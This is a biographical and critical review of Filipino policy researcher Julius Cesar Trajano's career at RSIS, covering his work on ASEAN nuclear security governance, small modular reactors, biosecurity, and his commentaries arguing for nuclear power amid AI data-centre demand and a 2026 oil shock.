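# Julius Cesar Trajano: career and research at the RSIS Centre for Non-Traditional Security Studies

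## Education, posts and research areas

Julius Cesar I. Trajano is a Filipino policy researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. He coordinates research there on nuclear security, the prevention of theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear or radioactive material. He also works on biosecurity, the protection of biological materials and research from misuse. Most of his proposals address the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Earlier in his career, he wrote about Philippine politics, typhoons, plastic waste and human trafficking.

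RSIS is a graduate school and think tank of Nanyang Technological University (NTU). It has five research centres and three research programmes, and offers master's degrees in strategic studies, international relations, international political economy and Asian studies. RSIS (2026) reported 160 master's and eight doctoral graduates for the 2024–2025 academic year in its annual review for 2025.

Trajano works in the school's Centre for Non-Traditional Security Studies (NTS Centre). Non-traditional security is the study of threats that are not mainly military, such as disasters, disease, climate change, trafficking and energy shortage. The research programmes named in RSIS's *Centre Staff Publications* are climate security, planetary health, food security, energy security, biosecurity, pandemics, and nuclear safety and security. This range has allowed Trajano to change subject several times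 without leaving the Centre. Mely Caballero-Anthony, a professor of international relations, heads the Centre and is his most frequent co-author.

### Education and posts

Trajano earned a Bachelor of Arts in Social Sciences (Area Studies), magna cum laude, from the University of the Philippines' Manila campus in 2006, according to RSIS's staff page. The only evidence of what he did over the next four years is an author's footnote to his journal article *Ethnic Nationalism and Separatism in West Papua, Indonesia* (Trajano, 2010). He described himself there as a master's student at the university's Asian Center and a history researcher at Vibal Publishing House, a publisher of academic materials, but gave no starting date for either. RSIS lists no master's degree from the Philippines, so he may not have finished that degree.

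He moved to Singapore in 2010 to study for a Master of Science in Asian Studies at RSIS, according to a first-person biography in NTS-Asia's *Meet the Expert*, a directory run by a network of research institutes. He received the degree in 2011. A speaker's biography, ARMAC's *Mr. Julius Cesar Trajano* (2018), adds that NTU awarded him an ASEAN Graduate Scholarship. (ARMAC is the ASEAN Regional Mine Action Center, which had invited him to speak about research on clearing landmines.)

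By his own account in the NTS-Asia directory, Trajano joined the RSIS staff in 2012 as a senior analyst. He used that title in the byline of his first listed RSIS commentary, on 27 June 2012, and still held it in October 2014, when *The Sustainability of Nuclear Energy in Southeast Asia* (Caballero-Anthony, Cook and colleagues, 2014) listed him as third of four authors. He used it again in a February 2015 commentary on nuclear safety (Trajano, 2015).

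The date of his promotion to associate research fellow is less certain. He used the title in the NTS-Asia biography, which is undated but mentions a recent joint article on regional norms for nuclear energy, almost certainly one published in the journal *Asian Perspective* in late 2015. He apparently still held the post around the middle of 2017, because Asia Times' *Author Archives* gives the title beside an article about the South China Sea written a year after the 2016 arbitration ruling. By 2018 he was a research fellow. ARMAC introduced him as one at its workshop that year, and RSIS called him one in *Stopping Dirty Bombs in Southeast Asia* (2018), a notice of 4 December about an online commentary. He held the same post in July 2026.

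Trajano or an organisation that employed or hosted him wrote each of these biographies. That matters more for their descriptions of his specialism, which tend to vary with the occasion, than for his degrees and job titles, which are easy to check and which the bylines confirm year by year. In December 2025, his biography in RSIS's *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence*, a report on biological risks, listed the Centre's biosecurity programme first and nuclear security second. A few months later, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank that had published his article on nuclear power, described him on its contributor page, *Julius Cesar Trajano*, as a specialist in the clean energy transition and nuclear energy governance, with no mention of biology.

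### Networks outside RSIS

Outside RSIS, Trajano has helped lead the International Nuclear Security Education Network (INSEN), which links universities and institutes that teach nuclear security or plan to. Participants at an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) workshop founded the network in March 2010. By July 2023 it had 204 member institutions in 71 countries, according to the chair's report in the IAEA's *Annual Meeting of the International Nuclear Security Education Network (INSEN)* (2023). One of its three working groups develops teaching materials, another helps members build curricula, and the third promotes the network and its events.

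Trajano's RSIS staff page lists him as a member of INSEN's leadership team from 2018 to 2022. It also calls him coordinating chair of the network's "Asia Working Group", a name ARMAC used in 2018. His December 2025 RSIS biography instead calls him chair of the "Asia-Pacific Regional Group". These are probably two names for one body, though no source records a change of name. The later name fits the network's structure better, because members at the 2023 meeting split into four regional groups, separate from the three working groups. The name on the staff page may therefore be out of date.

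He speaks for the network as well as organising. The agenda for the 2023 meeting in Vienna lists him on a panel about nuclear security as a matter of international security, with speakers from Serbia, the United States, Turkey and Ghana. Later that month Trajano (2023) turned a talk he had given to INSEN into a commentary on ASEAN's nuclear security agenda.

Trajano has belonged to the Nuclear Energy Experts Group of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia-Pacific (CSCAP) since 2015. CSCAP holds "Track 2" talks, which are unofficial and do not bind any government. The Pacific Forum's *Participant List* (2023), for a two-day meeting of the group in Singapore that August, names academics and staff of Thailand's Office of Atoms for Peace, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, Indonesia's national research agency, Malaysia's economy ministry and Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.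 Members can try out proposals on people who regulate or study reactors, although attendance is not evidence that any of them took a proposal up.

He has also become involved in biological policy through CSCAP. By December 2025 he was one of the organisers of its Study Group on Biosecurity and Health Security in the Asia-Pacific, which had recently met.

Trajano has also been a member of the Southeast Asia and the Asia-Pacific Security Sector Governance Networks since 2019. Security sector governance concerns how civilian institutions control armed forces, police and similar bodies and hold them to account. RSIS is the only source for these memberships, but his publications are consistent with them. In 2021 he contributed a long chapter to a book from DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on this subject. The chapter covers how Southeast Asian security forces responded to Covid-19.

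### How the subjects changed

RSIS keeps a dated list of Trajano's publications. The most useful part for tracing his interests is the commentaries, which are short pieces on current events. He has written them almost every year since 2012, and the list included 49 in July 2026. The table counts each commentary once, under the main subject of its title.

| Period | Nuclear | Philippine and regional politics | Biosecurity | Marine environment | Disasters | Other energy | Other | Total |
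|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2014–2016 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| 2017–2020 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2021–2022 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 2023–June 2026 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| All years | 20 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 49 |

Some of the sorting is a matter of judgement. A 2021 commentary on using nuclear technology against marine plastic counts as nuclear here, and one on the ASEAN Economic Community counts as politics, but moving either to another category would not change the pattern.

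Trajano began as a political analyst. In his first journal article, a 2010 study of West Papua, he examined why people in the western half of New Guinea had taken up arms against Indonesian rule. He traced the rebellion to political and economic grievances: foreign companies and the central government took the wealth from the territory's resources, the state moved settlers from Java and other crowded islands onto Papuan land, and soldiers committed abuses. His sympathy for the Papuans is plain, and his sources include the separatist movement's statement to a United Nations working group.

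The early commentaries were still about politics but turned to the Philippines and its neighbours. In the first, *Myanmar*, Trajano (2012) drew lessons for that country's reformers from the Philippines after the fall of Ferdinand Marcos in 1986. Rebel soldiers had made seven coup attempts against President Corazon Aquino, so he urged Myanmar to bring its army under civilian control and take over the army's businesses, since a force with its own income is hard to govern. He also wanted an independent judiciary and easier registration for civil society groups, as about 280 of an estimated 20,000 had registered by the end of 2011. He used the Philippines as a warning too, because killings of journalists and activists had continued there under an elected government.

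Trajano first published on disasters in November 2013, a week after Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines, and on nuclear energy in October 2014, in a four-author report on its prospects in Southeast Asia. Nuclear subjects account for 20 of the 49 commentaries and appear in every period after the first. He stopped publishing commentaries on politics for more than seven years, published three between February and June 2021, and has published none since.

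Trajano's other kinds of publication cover topics that his commentaries leave out. He took up marine protection in 2017, when he argued in the article carried by Asia Times that countries with rival claims in the South China Sea could build trust by protecting its environment together. That work led to research on plastic pollution, with policy reports in 2019 and 2023. His name is on the report of a 2015 roundtable on human trafficking, which was also the subject of a longer paper in 2018 and a co-written book chapter in 2020. In 2021 he published a paper on the rights of online freelance workers, followed in 2022 by a policy report on social protection for them.

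Trajano remained interested in peace and the conduct of armies throughout his career. A 2020 article in the *Asian Journal of Peacebuilding* examined the role of grassroots and local groups in the peace process in Mindanao, the southern Philippine region with a long history of armed conflict. In October 2025, he and Rachel Neild published a report with New York University School of Law on civilian oversight of armed forces as a means of preventing mass human rights violations, a topic close to the question he had put to Myanmar's reformers in 2012.

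Biosecurity is the latest major addition to Trajano's research areas. He published his first commentary on it on 14 December 2023, five days before one on a pledge to expand nuclear power, and has written about both subjects since. Of his 14 commentaries from 2023 to June 2026, seven are about nuclear issues and five are about biosecurity. He came to artificial intelligence through biology. It first appears in a commentary's title in May 2025, again that August, and then in the December 2025 policy report on AI and biotechnology.

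RSIS lists six areas of expertise on his staff page, including human security, disaster response, separatism in Southeast Asia and nuclear energy governance. Neither biosecurity nor AI is on the list. An identically worded list appears in the NTS-Asia directory beside the biography he wrote as an associate research fellow, no later than about 2017. The list is therefore out of date, and his dated publications are a much better guide to his present work.

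The list of commentaries leaves out co-authors, so a reader could take all 49 for his work alone. At least one is not. *Can ASEAN Develop a Robust Nuclear Energy Regime?* (Caballero-Anthony, Cook and colleagues, 2014) has four authors, with Trajano third. RSIS does name co-authors for journal articles, but it does not indicate who wrote what. The list also omits a 2026 essay on nuclear energy in Southeast Asia that he wrote for a collection from CSIS Indonesia, a think tank in Jakarta. Finally, the titles don't show why he changed subjects. The NTS Centre's funding and priorities may have mattered as much as his own curiosity.

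Julius Cesar Trajano could be confused with Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano, a research fellow in Future Issues and Technology at RSIS. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano writes on AI governance, including its lessons from nuclear regulation, and co-wrote *Managing the Threat of Nuclear Terrorism in Southeast Asia* (Nery and Trajano, 2026). Julius Cesar Trajano wrote none of these works.

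## Journal articles and a book on nuclear safety and security

Southeast Asia has no working nuclear power plant, but its hospitals, factories and laboratories already use radioactive material. Trajano's scholarly work on nuclear subjects is about how governments there should look after that material and prepare for reactors. Most of it is policy analysis in which he compares treaties, official plans and training programmes, points out gaps and recommends ways to close them.

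### Safety, security and safeguards

Specialists group the risks of civilian nuclear work under three headings, which they call the "3S". Nuclear safety means preventing unintended harm, such as the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems and three reactor cores melted.

Nuclear security deals with people who intend harm, and it covers medical and industrial radioactive sources as well as reactor fuel. Stealing a capsule of radioactive iridium, which companies use to inspect welds, is therefore a breach of nuclear security. In August 2018, Trajano wrote a commentary on missing iridium.

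Whitlock, Newton and Lee, in *Safeguards by design*, describe safeguards as technical measures the IAEA uses to verify independently that a country has not misused its facilities or diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. For example, an inspector may count the spent fuel in a cooling pond and compare the total with the operator's records.

These aims can conflict: a door that opens at a push lets staff escape from a fire, but it also lets a thief out. The aims also involve different people, from plant engineers to border police and international inspectors, which is one reason a country new to nuclear power finds them hard to coordinate. Caballero-Anthony and colleagues already used the three headings in 2014 to describe ASEAN's task.

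### Regional norms and security culture

A year later, two of those four authors, Caballero-Anthony and Trajano (2015), published a longer study, *The State of Nuclear Energy in ASEAN*, on the region's nuclear plans and the shared norms that might govern them. They found that the Fukushima accident had not dampened those plans, despite worries about safety. Governments had strategic reasons for their interest, since they saw nuclear power as an alternative source of energy. Caballero-Anthony and Trajano proposed closer regional cooperation, and returned to the idea in a 2017 book chapter on the same norms and challenges.

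Trajano then turned from governments to the people who handle the material. Security culture means the shared habits and attitudes that make an organisation's staff take security seriously, and safety culture is the equivalent for preventing accidents. RSIS (2017) published *Fukushima Six Years After*, a commentary on his publication list, in March of that year. It gives two examples of the "questioning attitude" that both cultures require: a reactor operator who challenges a superior's assumption that the plant is safe, and a doctor in a cancer centre who queries an unexpected change in a patient's treatment settings. The NTS Centre held a roundtable on the subject that October. Its announcement, RSIS's *Enhancing Nuclear Safety-Security Culture in East Asia*, called the lack of such a culture a bigger risk than the technology itself.

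*A policy analysis of nuclear safety culture and security culture* (Trajano, 2019) examines what Southeast Asia could learn from South Korea, China and Japan, which have run reactors for decades. Trajano compared policies in the two regions to find good practice that newcomers could adopt. The study covers the three countries' limitations as well as their strengths. The 2017 commentary had already criticised East Asia's main users of nuclear power for neglecting human and organisational factors.

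Good practice may also work less well in another country. NTI's *Rising to the Challenge* (2026), a collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, summarises Dmitry Kovchegin's work on how national culture affects security. One trait Kovchegin studied is "power distance", the degree to which people accept unequal authority. Where power distance is high, a junior employee may not question a superior, even if the training manual recommends it.

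Another limitation of the method is that comparing policies can show which countries have a security culture programme, but not whether it changes how staff behave. Indonesia's nuclear energy agency came closer to finding out when it assessed security culture at the country's three research reactors and used the results to identify weaknesses, but this was a self-assessment. To find out whether such a programme reduces risk, researchers would need something like repeated tests of how staff respond to a staged intrusion, before and after training.

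### Three proposals for the Asia-Pacific

Trajano and Caballero-Anthony (2020) asked in *The Future of Nuclear Security in the Asia-Pacific* whether the cooperation ASEAN had built among its members could extend to the wider region. They worked almost entirely from documents: IAEA guides, ASEAN statements and work plans, lists of treaty ratifications and a database of incidents.

They looked beyond ASEAN for two reasons. First, an accident or attack abroad could affect its members whatever they decided about their own reactors, since China had three plants near Vietnam and Bangladesh was building one 500 kilometres from Myanmar. Second, radioactive material was going missing. The database recorded five cases of loss, theft or trafficking in Southeast Asia from 2013 to 2018, and 43 in Northeast Asia. These numbers are hard to interpret because a country with few detectors and poor records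 will report few losses.

Their plan centres on ASEANTOM, the ASEAN Network of Regulatory Bodies on Atomic Energy, which first met in 2013. National regulators use it to exchange information and train staff, often with money and experts from the IAEA and the European Union. In 2018 the leaders of the East Asia Summit, which brings ASEAN together with eight other countries including China, Russia and the United States, singled out the network in a joint statement on nuclear security. Trajano and Caballero-Anthony treated that statement as an opportunity.

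They proposed an action plan that would open ASEANTOM's workshops and technical projects to other Asia-Pacific countries. Much of the training already existed. Since 2017, Thailand had been helping Cambodia and Laos, which were short of trained staff and rules for radioactive sources. Australia had launched a partnership to protect high-risk sources in 2004. Malaysia ran a course for people who train border and other front-line officers to detect smuggled material. The authors wanted universities in INSEN, the nuclear security education network, to help offer this course across the region.

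They also wanted those universities to run a regular course for lecturers. RSIS and the IAEA had tried one in October 2019, when about 20 teachers and trainers spent five days designing curricula from the IAEA's 32 model courses. In a survey afterwards, 81% of participants said that attending would encourage them to introduce nuclear security teaching at their institutions, and 87% said it would encourage closer cooperation with similar institutions. This survey is the article's only first-hand data, and it is weak evidence because the percentages represent about 17 people at most, who were telling the organisers about their intentions rather than their actions.

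A nuclear security centre of excellence is a national institute that trains officials and gives them technical support. Trajano and Caballero-Anthony listed six such centres in the two regions.

| Country | Centre | Founded | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Integrated Support Center for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Nuclear Security | 2010 | Training and technical support for officials, policy research |
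| Malaysia | Nuclear Security Support Centre | 2012 | Training for security and law enforcement officers |
| Indonesia | Centre for Security Culture and Assessment | 2014 | Culture assessments, training and drills |
| Indonesia | Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security and Emergency Preparedness | 2014 | Technical support, emergency coordination |
| South Korea | International Nuclear Nonproliferation and Security Academy | 2014 | Training in safeguards, security and export control |
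| China | State Nuclear Security Technology Center | 2015 | Education, training and certification |

The proposed network would link these centres with INSEN universities, which could stand in for centres in countries that had none. Members would share experts and teaching materials and spend more time on human behaviour, because training centres in the Philippines, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam had concentrated on technical skills. The network could build on some existing practical cooperation. In August 2018, Malaysia's centre hosted an exercise in which Malaysian, Indonesian and Philippine officials rehearsed their response to a nuclear threat at sea.

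Salisbury and Hobbs had already urged the East Asian centres to collaborate more, in a Stanley Foundation brief that the article cites. The authors had a stake in the idea because RSIS belongs to INSEN and Trajano was then one of the network's leaders. They did not compare the network with other uses of the same money, such as hiring more inspectors for national regulators.

The proposal on emergency preparedness would give ASEANTOM the most responsibility. It had begun a project with the IAEA in 2016 to build a regional database of environmental radioactivity, and the two had reviewed nuclear and radiological hazards in all the ASEAN states. The European Union was helping it plan an early-warning network of radiation monitors. ASEANTOM was drafting an emergency protocol with the AHA Centre, ASEAN's disaster-response body. Trajano and Caballero-Anthony wanted to extend the hazard review and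 the monitoring network to the whole Asia-Pacific, under a strategy that the East Asia Summit would adopt. An early warning is useful only if the country where the accident happens shares its readings quickly, so the network would depend heavily on China, Japan and South Korea, which have the reactors.

Later sources call for this kind of cooperation more often than they show governments adopting the proposals. ASEANTOM's role was on the agenda of the CSCAP experts' meeting in August 2023, according to RSIS's *The Future of Nuclear Energy in the Asia-Pacific* (2023). In *Is Southeast Asia's Nuclear Power Ambition Within Reach?*, Trajano and Caballero-Anthony (2024) were still urging governments to strengthen their existing frameworks before turning to small reactors. In May 2026, an RSIS fact sheet (2026) listed falling student interest in nuclear subjects and uncertain funding after 2027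 among the difficulties. Trajano and Caballero-Anthony had already questioned in 2020 how long grants from the IAEA, the European Union and individual countries would last.

### ASEAN's consensus and the works of 2022

ASEAN decides by consensus and generally leaves members to carry out decisions as they see fit, which is an obstacle to all three proposals. ASEANTOM can invite regulators to workshops but has no power to make a government ratify a treaty, fund an inspectorate or publish its radiation data.

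A table of treaty commitments in the 2020 article is good evidence of the problem. Only Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam had accepted every instrument listed, while Brunei had ratified just one, the treaty banning nuclear tests. Five of ASEAN's ten members at the time had ratified the amendment to the main convention on protecting nuclear material, which extends the convention's rules to material in domestic use and storage. Even the voluntary code of conduct on radioactive sources lacked the support of some members.

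Trajano and Caballero-Anthony proposed working within the existing system. They wanted every member to join the treaties, but their proposals depend on training, shared data and peer contact, none of which requires a government to give up authority. They asked for a "flexible approach" that would suit different national priorities. This makes agreement more likely but leaves the states with the weakest regulation free to do the least. The two authors left open whether ASEANTOM could acquire the capacity to lead the region. The opinion article *Securing ASEAN's Nuclear Future* (Modern Diplomacy, 2025) was more impatient in tone and called on ASEAN to move from consensus to action.

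ASEAN has had more success with declarations of principle. In *Examining Southeast Asia's Diplomacy on Nuclear Disarmament and Nuclear Security*, Caballero-Anthony and Trajano (2022) credited ASEAN with helping to bring about negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They presented its regional work on nuclear security as support for a second global norm. The two are only partly comparable, because a government without nuclear weapons gives up little by banning them but needs money and inspectors to secure every hospital's radiation source.

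The same year Trajano published *Ready for Nuclear Energy?*, which RSIS lists as a policy review of the Philippines' nuclear plan and its part in ASEANTOM. The country already had the mothballed 621-megawatt Bataan plant, and the president had ordered a review of whether it was safe and repairable. Carlo Arcilla, director of the Philippine Nuclear Research Institute, which represents the country in ASEANTOM, argued that reviving the plant was the fastest way to get nuclear power. The legal groundwork was less advanced. According to the 2020 article, the Philippines had signed but not ratified the conventions on nuclear safety, radioactive waste and nuclear terrorism.

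Caballero-Anthony and Trajano also edited *Nuclear Governance in the Asia-Pacific* (Routledge, 2022) and wrote its introduction. The book probably came out of a research project they ran at RSIS. RSIS's *Mapping Regional Frameworks for Nuclear Energy Governance in the Asia Pacific* describes the project's aims as studying national nuclear power plans, examining the regulations, and exploring whether a wider regional framework was feasible. The 2026 RSIS fact sheet draws on a further work, which they edited in 2025.

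### Small modular reactors

A small modular reactor (SMR) produces up to about 300 megawatts of electricity, and manufacturers intend to build much of it in a factory. Trajano (2025), in *Deploying Small Modular Reactors in East Asia*, reviewed projects in Northeast Asia, where countries are investing in the technology, and developments in Southeast Asia, where governments are considering buying it. He asked how these reactors would affect existing safety and security rules. He recommended that countries in the region take an active part in reviewing those rules and, where necessary, reshape them for the new designs.

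The article appears to have developed from RSIS's *The Future of Small Modular Reactors*, a July 2023 paper by Trajano and Alvin Chew, because the two abstracts share much of their wording. Trajano and Chew identified regulation, operation and maintenance, spent fuel and the 3S as the main challenges, and assigned roles to international safety and security regimes, national regulators and the companies that sell reactors. Jor-Shan Choi, a retired scientist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, had discussed similar issues at an NTS Centre seminar in May 2022. RSIS's *A Nuclear 3S Assessment for Small Modular Reactors in East Asia* (2022) is a record of that seminar. At least 30 designs were then in development, so a regulator could not learn the rules for just one standard type.

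Many SMRs have passive systems, which cool the reactor by gravity and natural convection when pumps or power fail. According to a 2026 opinion article in the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld, these features lower some risks, but safety still depends on regulation, maintenance, emergency planning and institutional culture. Earthquakes and typhoons add to the demands on a Philippine site. Safer designs still need a competent regulator, which supports Trajano's case for strengthening governance first.

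Trajano and Caballero-Anthony wrote in 2020 that floating nuclear power plants might give island countries cheaper power and meet less political opposition than large plants on land. They also warned that a leak could damage the South China Sea and the livelihoods of people on its coasts, and that piracy, hijacking, terrorism and territorial disputes could threaten the plants. Legal responsibility is also complicated, because one country may build a floating reactor, tow it past several others and moor it in the waters of another. The book chapter *Floating Nuclear Power Plants, Nonproliferation Norms, and the Law of the Sea* (2026) recounts that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called in 2023 for thorough analysis of the safeguards and legal implications.

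Some advanced designs would also run for ten years or more without new fuel, which would mean fewer shipments for a thief to attack but would complicate safeguards. The IAEA developed its safeguards methods largely for water-cooled reactors that refuel every year or two, giving inspectors a regular chance to check the fuel. *Analysis of safeguards verification challenges for long-life Small Modular Reactor cores*, from Belgium's nuclear research centre SCK CEN, identifies the mismatch between these methods and long-life cores as a new problem for inspectors.

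Designers could make inspection easier by planning for it from the start, for example by leaving room for cameras and seals. Specialists call this "safeguards by design". The IAEA encourages it but cannot require it, and many developers of advanced reactors are unaware of what safeguards involve, according to Mayhew (2024) of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Southeast Asian governments could have some influence as customers by making safeguards by design a condition of purchase.

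Fuel supply may weaken that influence, because a country with only one possible fuel supplier is poorly placed to dictate terms. Many advanced SMRs need high-assay low-enriched uranium, which contains a larger share of the fissile isotope than ordinary reactor fuel. Kim (2025) writes in *The Washington Quarterly* that Russia has a near-monopoly on supplying this fuel, and that Russia and China are likely to gain a large early lead in the reactors as well.

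The abstract and keywords of Trajano's 2025 article do not mention digital control, remote operation, cyber risk or AI, and neither does the summary of his 2023 paper with Chew. These topics are therefore not among the main governance questions he raises about SMRs, although other specialists treat all but AI as central. Many of these reactors will rely on new digital control systems, and the IAEA's *SMR Digital Technologies and Computer Security* reports on a meeting about the resulting risks, including those from remote and autonomous control and complex digital supply chains. Some vendors consider remote operation essential to their business, according to a report from Sandia National Laboratories, but it is new to the nuclear industry and its security implications are poorly understood.

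The omission matters for the countries Trajano writes about. Indonesia and the Philippines have many islands where a small reactor might be attractive but specialist staff would be scarce, so a vendor would have good reason to offer to operate it remotely. Regulators in both countries would then need to examine the communication links as well as the reactor.

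## Commentaries on nuclear power, AI data centres and the non-proliferation treaty

In his journal articles, Trajano mostly asks how Southeast Asian governments should regulate reactors if they build them. In short pieces for policymakers and the public between December 2025 and June 2026, he also argued that the region needs nuclear power. He first cited AI's demand for electricity and, in early 2026, added the war in the Middle East, which had cut off much of Asia's oil and gas.

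### AI demand as a reason for reactors

Trajano used AI's demand for electricity to argue for nuclear power in an RSIS commentary of 9 December 2025, *Southeast Asia's Nuclear Future* (Trajano, 2025). AI data centres need a large and constant supply of electricity, and he expected demand from those in Southeast Asia to more than double by 2030. He wrote that renewable energy "will not be enough to support the region's AI boom" and presented nuclear plants, which supply low-carbon power day and night, as a complement to solar and wind. He cited a US$80 billion agreement between the US government and the reactor maker Westinghouse as a sign that AI was already driving new construction.

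His support depended on governments earning public trust by educating people and giving them a real say in decisions, training staff, and working with the IAEA and ASEANTOM. Some had started. The Philippines had passed a law on nuclear regulation and was seeking funding for reactors it wanted running by 2032. Indonesia's research agency planned to train 4,900 nuclear specialists by 2040. Trajano saw a difficulty with such training plans because students hesitate to prepare for an industry their country may never build.

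The AI argument was a late addition. An earlier RSIS piece from October 2025, *Nuclear Power and Sustainable Development in Southeast Asia*, has much of the same text on trust and training but does not mention AI. In it, Trajano also judged that the region's first plant would more likely be a large conventional reactor than "an untested technology", a judgement he left out in December.

### Timing and alternatives

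The forecast that demand will double comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body separate from the IAEA. The figure in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* covers all of the region's data centres, not only those that run AI. According to the same analysis, a company can have a data centre working in two to three years, while power infrastructure takes longer. Even if the Philippines meets its target, its first reactor will start two years after the surge that Trajano used to justify it.

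Read most charitably, his argument is that reactors could still supply data centres in the late 2030s. A forecast for 2030 is the wrong evidence for that claim, and longer forecasts are much less certain. The IEA's scenarios for the electricity use of the world's data centres in 2035 range from about 700 terawatt-hours (TWh) to more than 1,700. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports a 17% rise in that year.

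His claim about renewables is weaker still. He linked to Eco-Business' *A third of Southeast Asia's data centres could be powered by renewable energy by 2030*, a news article about a study by the energy think tank Ember. Shabrina Nadhila, the study's lead author, told Eco-Business that solar and wind were "not the full solution" to the AI boom, but she wanted to add batteries and use energy more efficiently, and did not mention nuclear power. Renewables could also supply more than a third. According to Ember's *From AI to emissions*, solar and wind could meet around 30% of data-centre demand before the grid needs battery storage. Trajano did not discuss batteries in December. He may be right that solar, wind and batteries would be too expensive for round-the-clock supply in some places, but he would need to compare costs to show it.

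Malaysia's data centres used 9 TWh of electricity in 2024 and could need 68 TWh by 2030, according to Ember figures in GreentechLead's *Can Southeast Asia's data centre boom align with renewable energy goals?* The Philippines aims to have 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity in 2032. Running 90% of the time, that capacity would produce about 9.5 TWh a year, less than a sixth of the projected increase in demand from Malaysia's data centres alone.

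Solar power is likely to grow much more than nuclear power over the next decade. The IEA's *Energy outlook to 2050 based on today's policy settings* projects that the region's solar output will rise from 44 TWh in 2024 to almost 200 TWh in 2035. Solar and nuclear output are not interchangeable, because solar panels don't produce power at night, but the gap is very large. The IEA also attributes most of the region's growth in electricity demand to buildings and industry, with data centres as a new and highly localised addition. Trajano could have made a stronger case for nuclear power by citing air conditioners and factories, which will add to demand for decades.

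Trajano wrote in December that various countries in the region were considering nuclear power as their "main clean energy source". The IEA's *Southeast Asia Energy Outlook 2026* gives it a much smaller role. If governments achieve every target they have announced, nuclear plants meet almost 10% of the growth in electricity demand to 2050. The IEA does not treat its scenarios as forecasts, and it drew them up before the 2026 oil crisis, so they leave out anything governments have decided in response.

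### National plans

The table lists the main national plans. The Philippine targets come from Trajano's work, and the Vietnamese and Indonesian ones from Energy for Growth Hub's *2025 Update* (2025). The last column gives each country's place in the IAEA's sequence for countries new to nuclear power, as reported in Reccessary's *IAEA maps out 5-stage plan for first nuclear plant* (2025). The sequence moves from "consideration" to "preparation" and later to construction.

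| Country | Stated aim | IAEA stage in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 1.2 GW by 2032 and 4.8 GW by 2050 | Preparation |
| Vietnam | First plants between 2030 and 2035 | Preparation |
| Indonesia | 10 GW by 2040 | Consideration |
| Malaysia | No target | Consideration |
| Thailand | No target | Consideration |
| Singapore | No decision on whether to build | Not given |

In March 2026, Vietnam signed an agreement with Russia to build the Ninh Thuan 1 plant, a project it had shelved in 2016. The schedules are tight. Indonesia, for example, wants all 4,900 of its planned specialists and 10 GW of nuclear capacity by 2040, so it would have to license and build its first plants with a smaller workforce.

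ASEAN governments were still exploring nuclear power in October 2026. *ASEAN nations assessing nuclear energy option* (Pipe, 2026) reported from an industry conference in Manila that they were taking a "pragmatic look" at it. That month, *How small modular reactors put nuclear energy back on the table* (Ang, 2026) traced Singapore's change of attitude to March 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine was worsening an existing energy crisis.

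As Trajano said, data centres influence some of these decisions. They revived Malaysia's nuclear plans, according to an Associated Press report that Michigan Public (2026) carried in March. Malaysia has more than 500 operating data centres, and a standard AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households.

### Four articles after the oil shock

In early 2026, the conflict that followed US strikes on Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. Southeast Asia had been buying around 60% of its imported crude oil and a third of its imported gas from the Middle East. Trajano wrote four articles on nuclear power over the following months, and energy security replaced AI as his main argument. He pointed out that uranium is cheap for the energy it yields and that a country can store enough to last through a long disruption.

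The first commentary, *Nuclear Energy's New Momentum* (Trajano, 2026), followed a summit in Paris in March. By then, thirty-eight countries had pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, to about 1,200 GW. Trajano cited an industry projection of 1,446 GW, but it assumes that governments will meet their targets, which is uncertain. He focused more on the workforce. Southeast Asia has too few people with practical experience of reactors or of regulating them, and he warned that countries that build first could end up with "paper regulators" that depend on vendors or foreign governments. Such a regulator could not properly check a vendor's safety claims because it would rely on the vendor to explain them.

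In April he turned to SMRs, whose regulation he had studied in his journal work. In the Lowy Institute's *From oil shock to nuclear surge in Asia* (2026), he argued that SMRs suit islands and weak grids better than large reactors do. He conceded that early models would probably cost more per kilowatt than established designs, and said governments should compare them with solar, wind and storage, which were all getting cheaper. He called nuclear power a long-term option "rather than a quick fix". This position is more careful than the one he took in December, and it largely answers the objection about timing.

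His Fortune article nine days later, *Asia is turning to coal in the Iran crisis* (Trajano, 2026), was bolder. The Philippines, Japan, Thailand and South Korea had turned to coal, but he predicted that this would be temporary and that Asia's energy future lay in nuclear power, "the only fuel able to provide regular electricity". That description is wrong as it stands, because coal and gas plants can run around the clock, and so can some low-carbon sources. Hydropower supplies up to 75% of electricity in Laos, according to the IEA, which expects geothermal capacity, concentrated in Indonesia and the Philippines, to more than double over the next decade. Trajano was still cautious about regulators, wanting them to be independent and well funded, with the power to license, inspect and enforce. He cited Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power as an example of what can happen when a government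 loses public support.

He gave his fullest account of the conditions in June, in an essay for CSIS Indonesia's collection *Outlook of 2026 ASEAN and Related Summits* (Mantong, Rafitrandi and Kharisma, 2026). He called for "governance before infrastructure", meaning that a government should have laws, an independent regulator, emergency plans and a waste policy in place before it commits to construction. He was also franker than before about ASEANTOM's limited influence over national law, which he attributed partly to ASEAN's principle of non-interference.

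In the June essay, Trajano called for cybersecurity to be part of reactor design and licensing from the start, a point missing from his earlier work on SMRs. Companies may put small reactors close to cities, factories and data centres, so he wanted regulators to rethink emergency zones and security perimeters for each site. He also wanted the state to keep control of safety and security as foreign and private firms became more involved.

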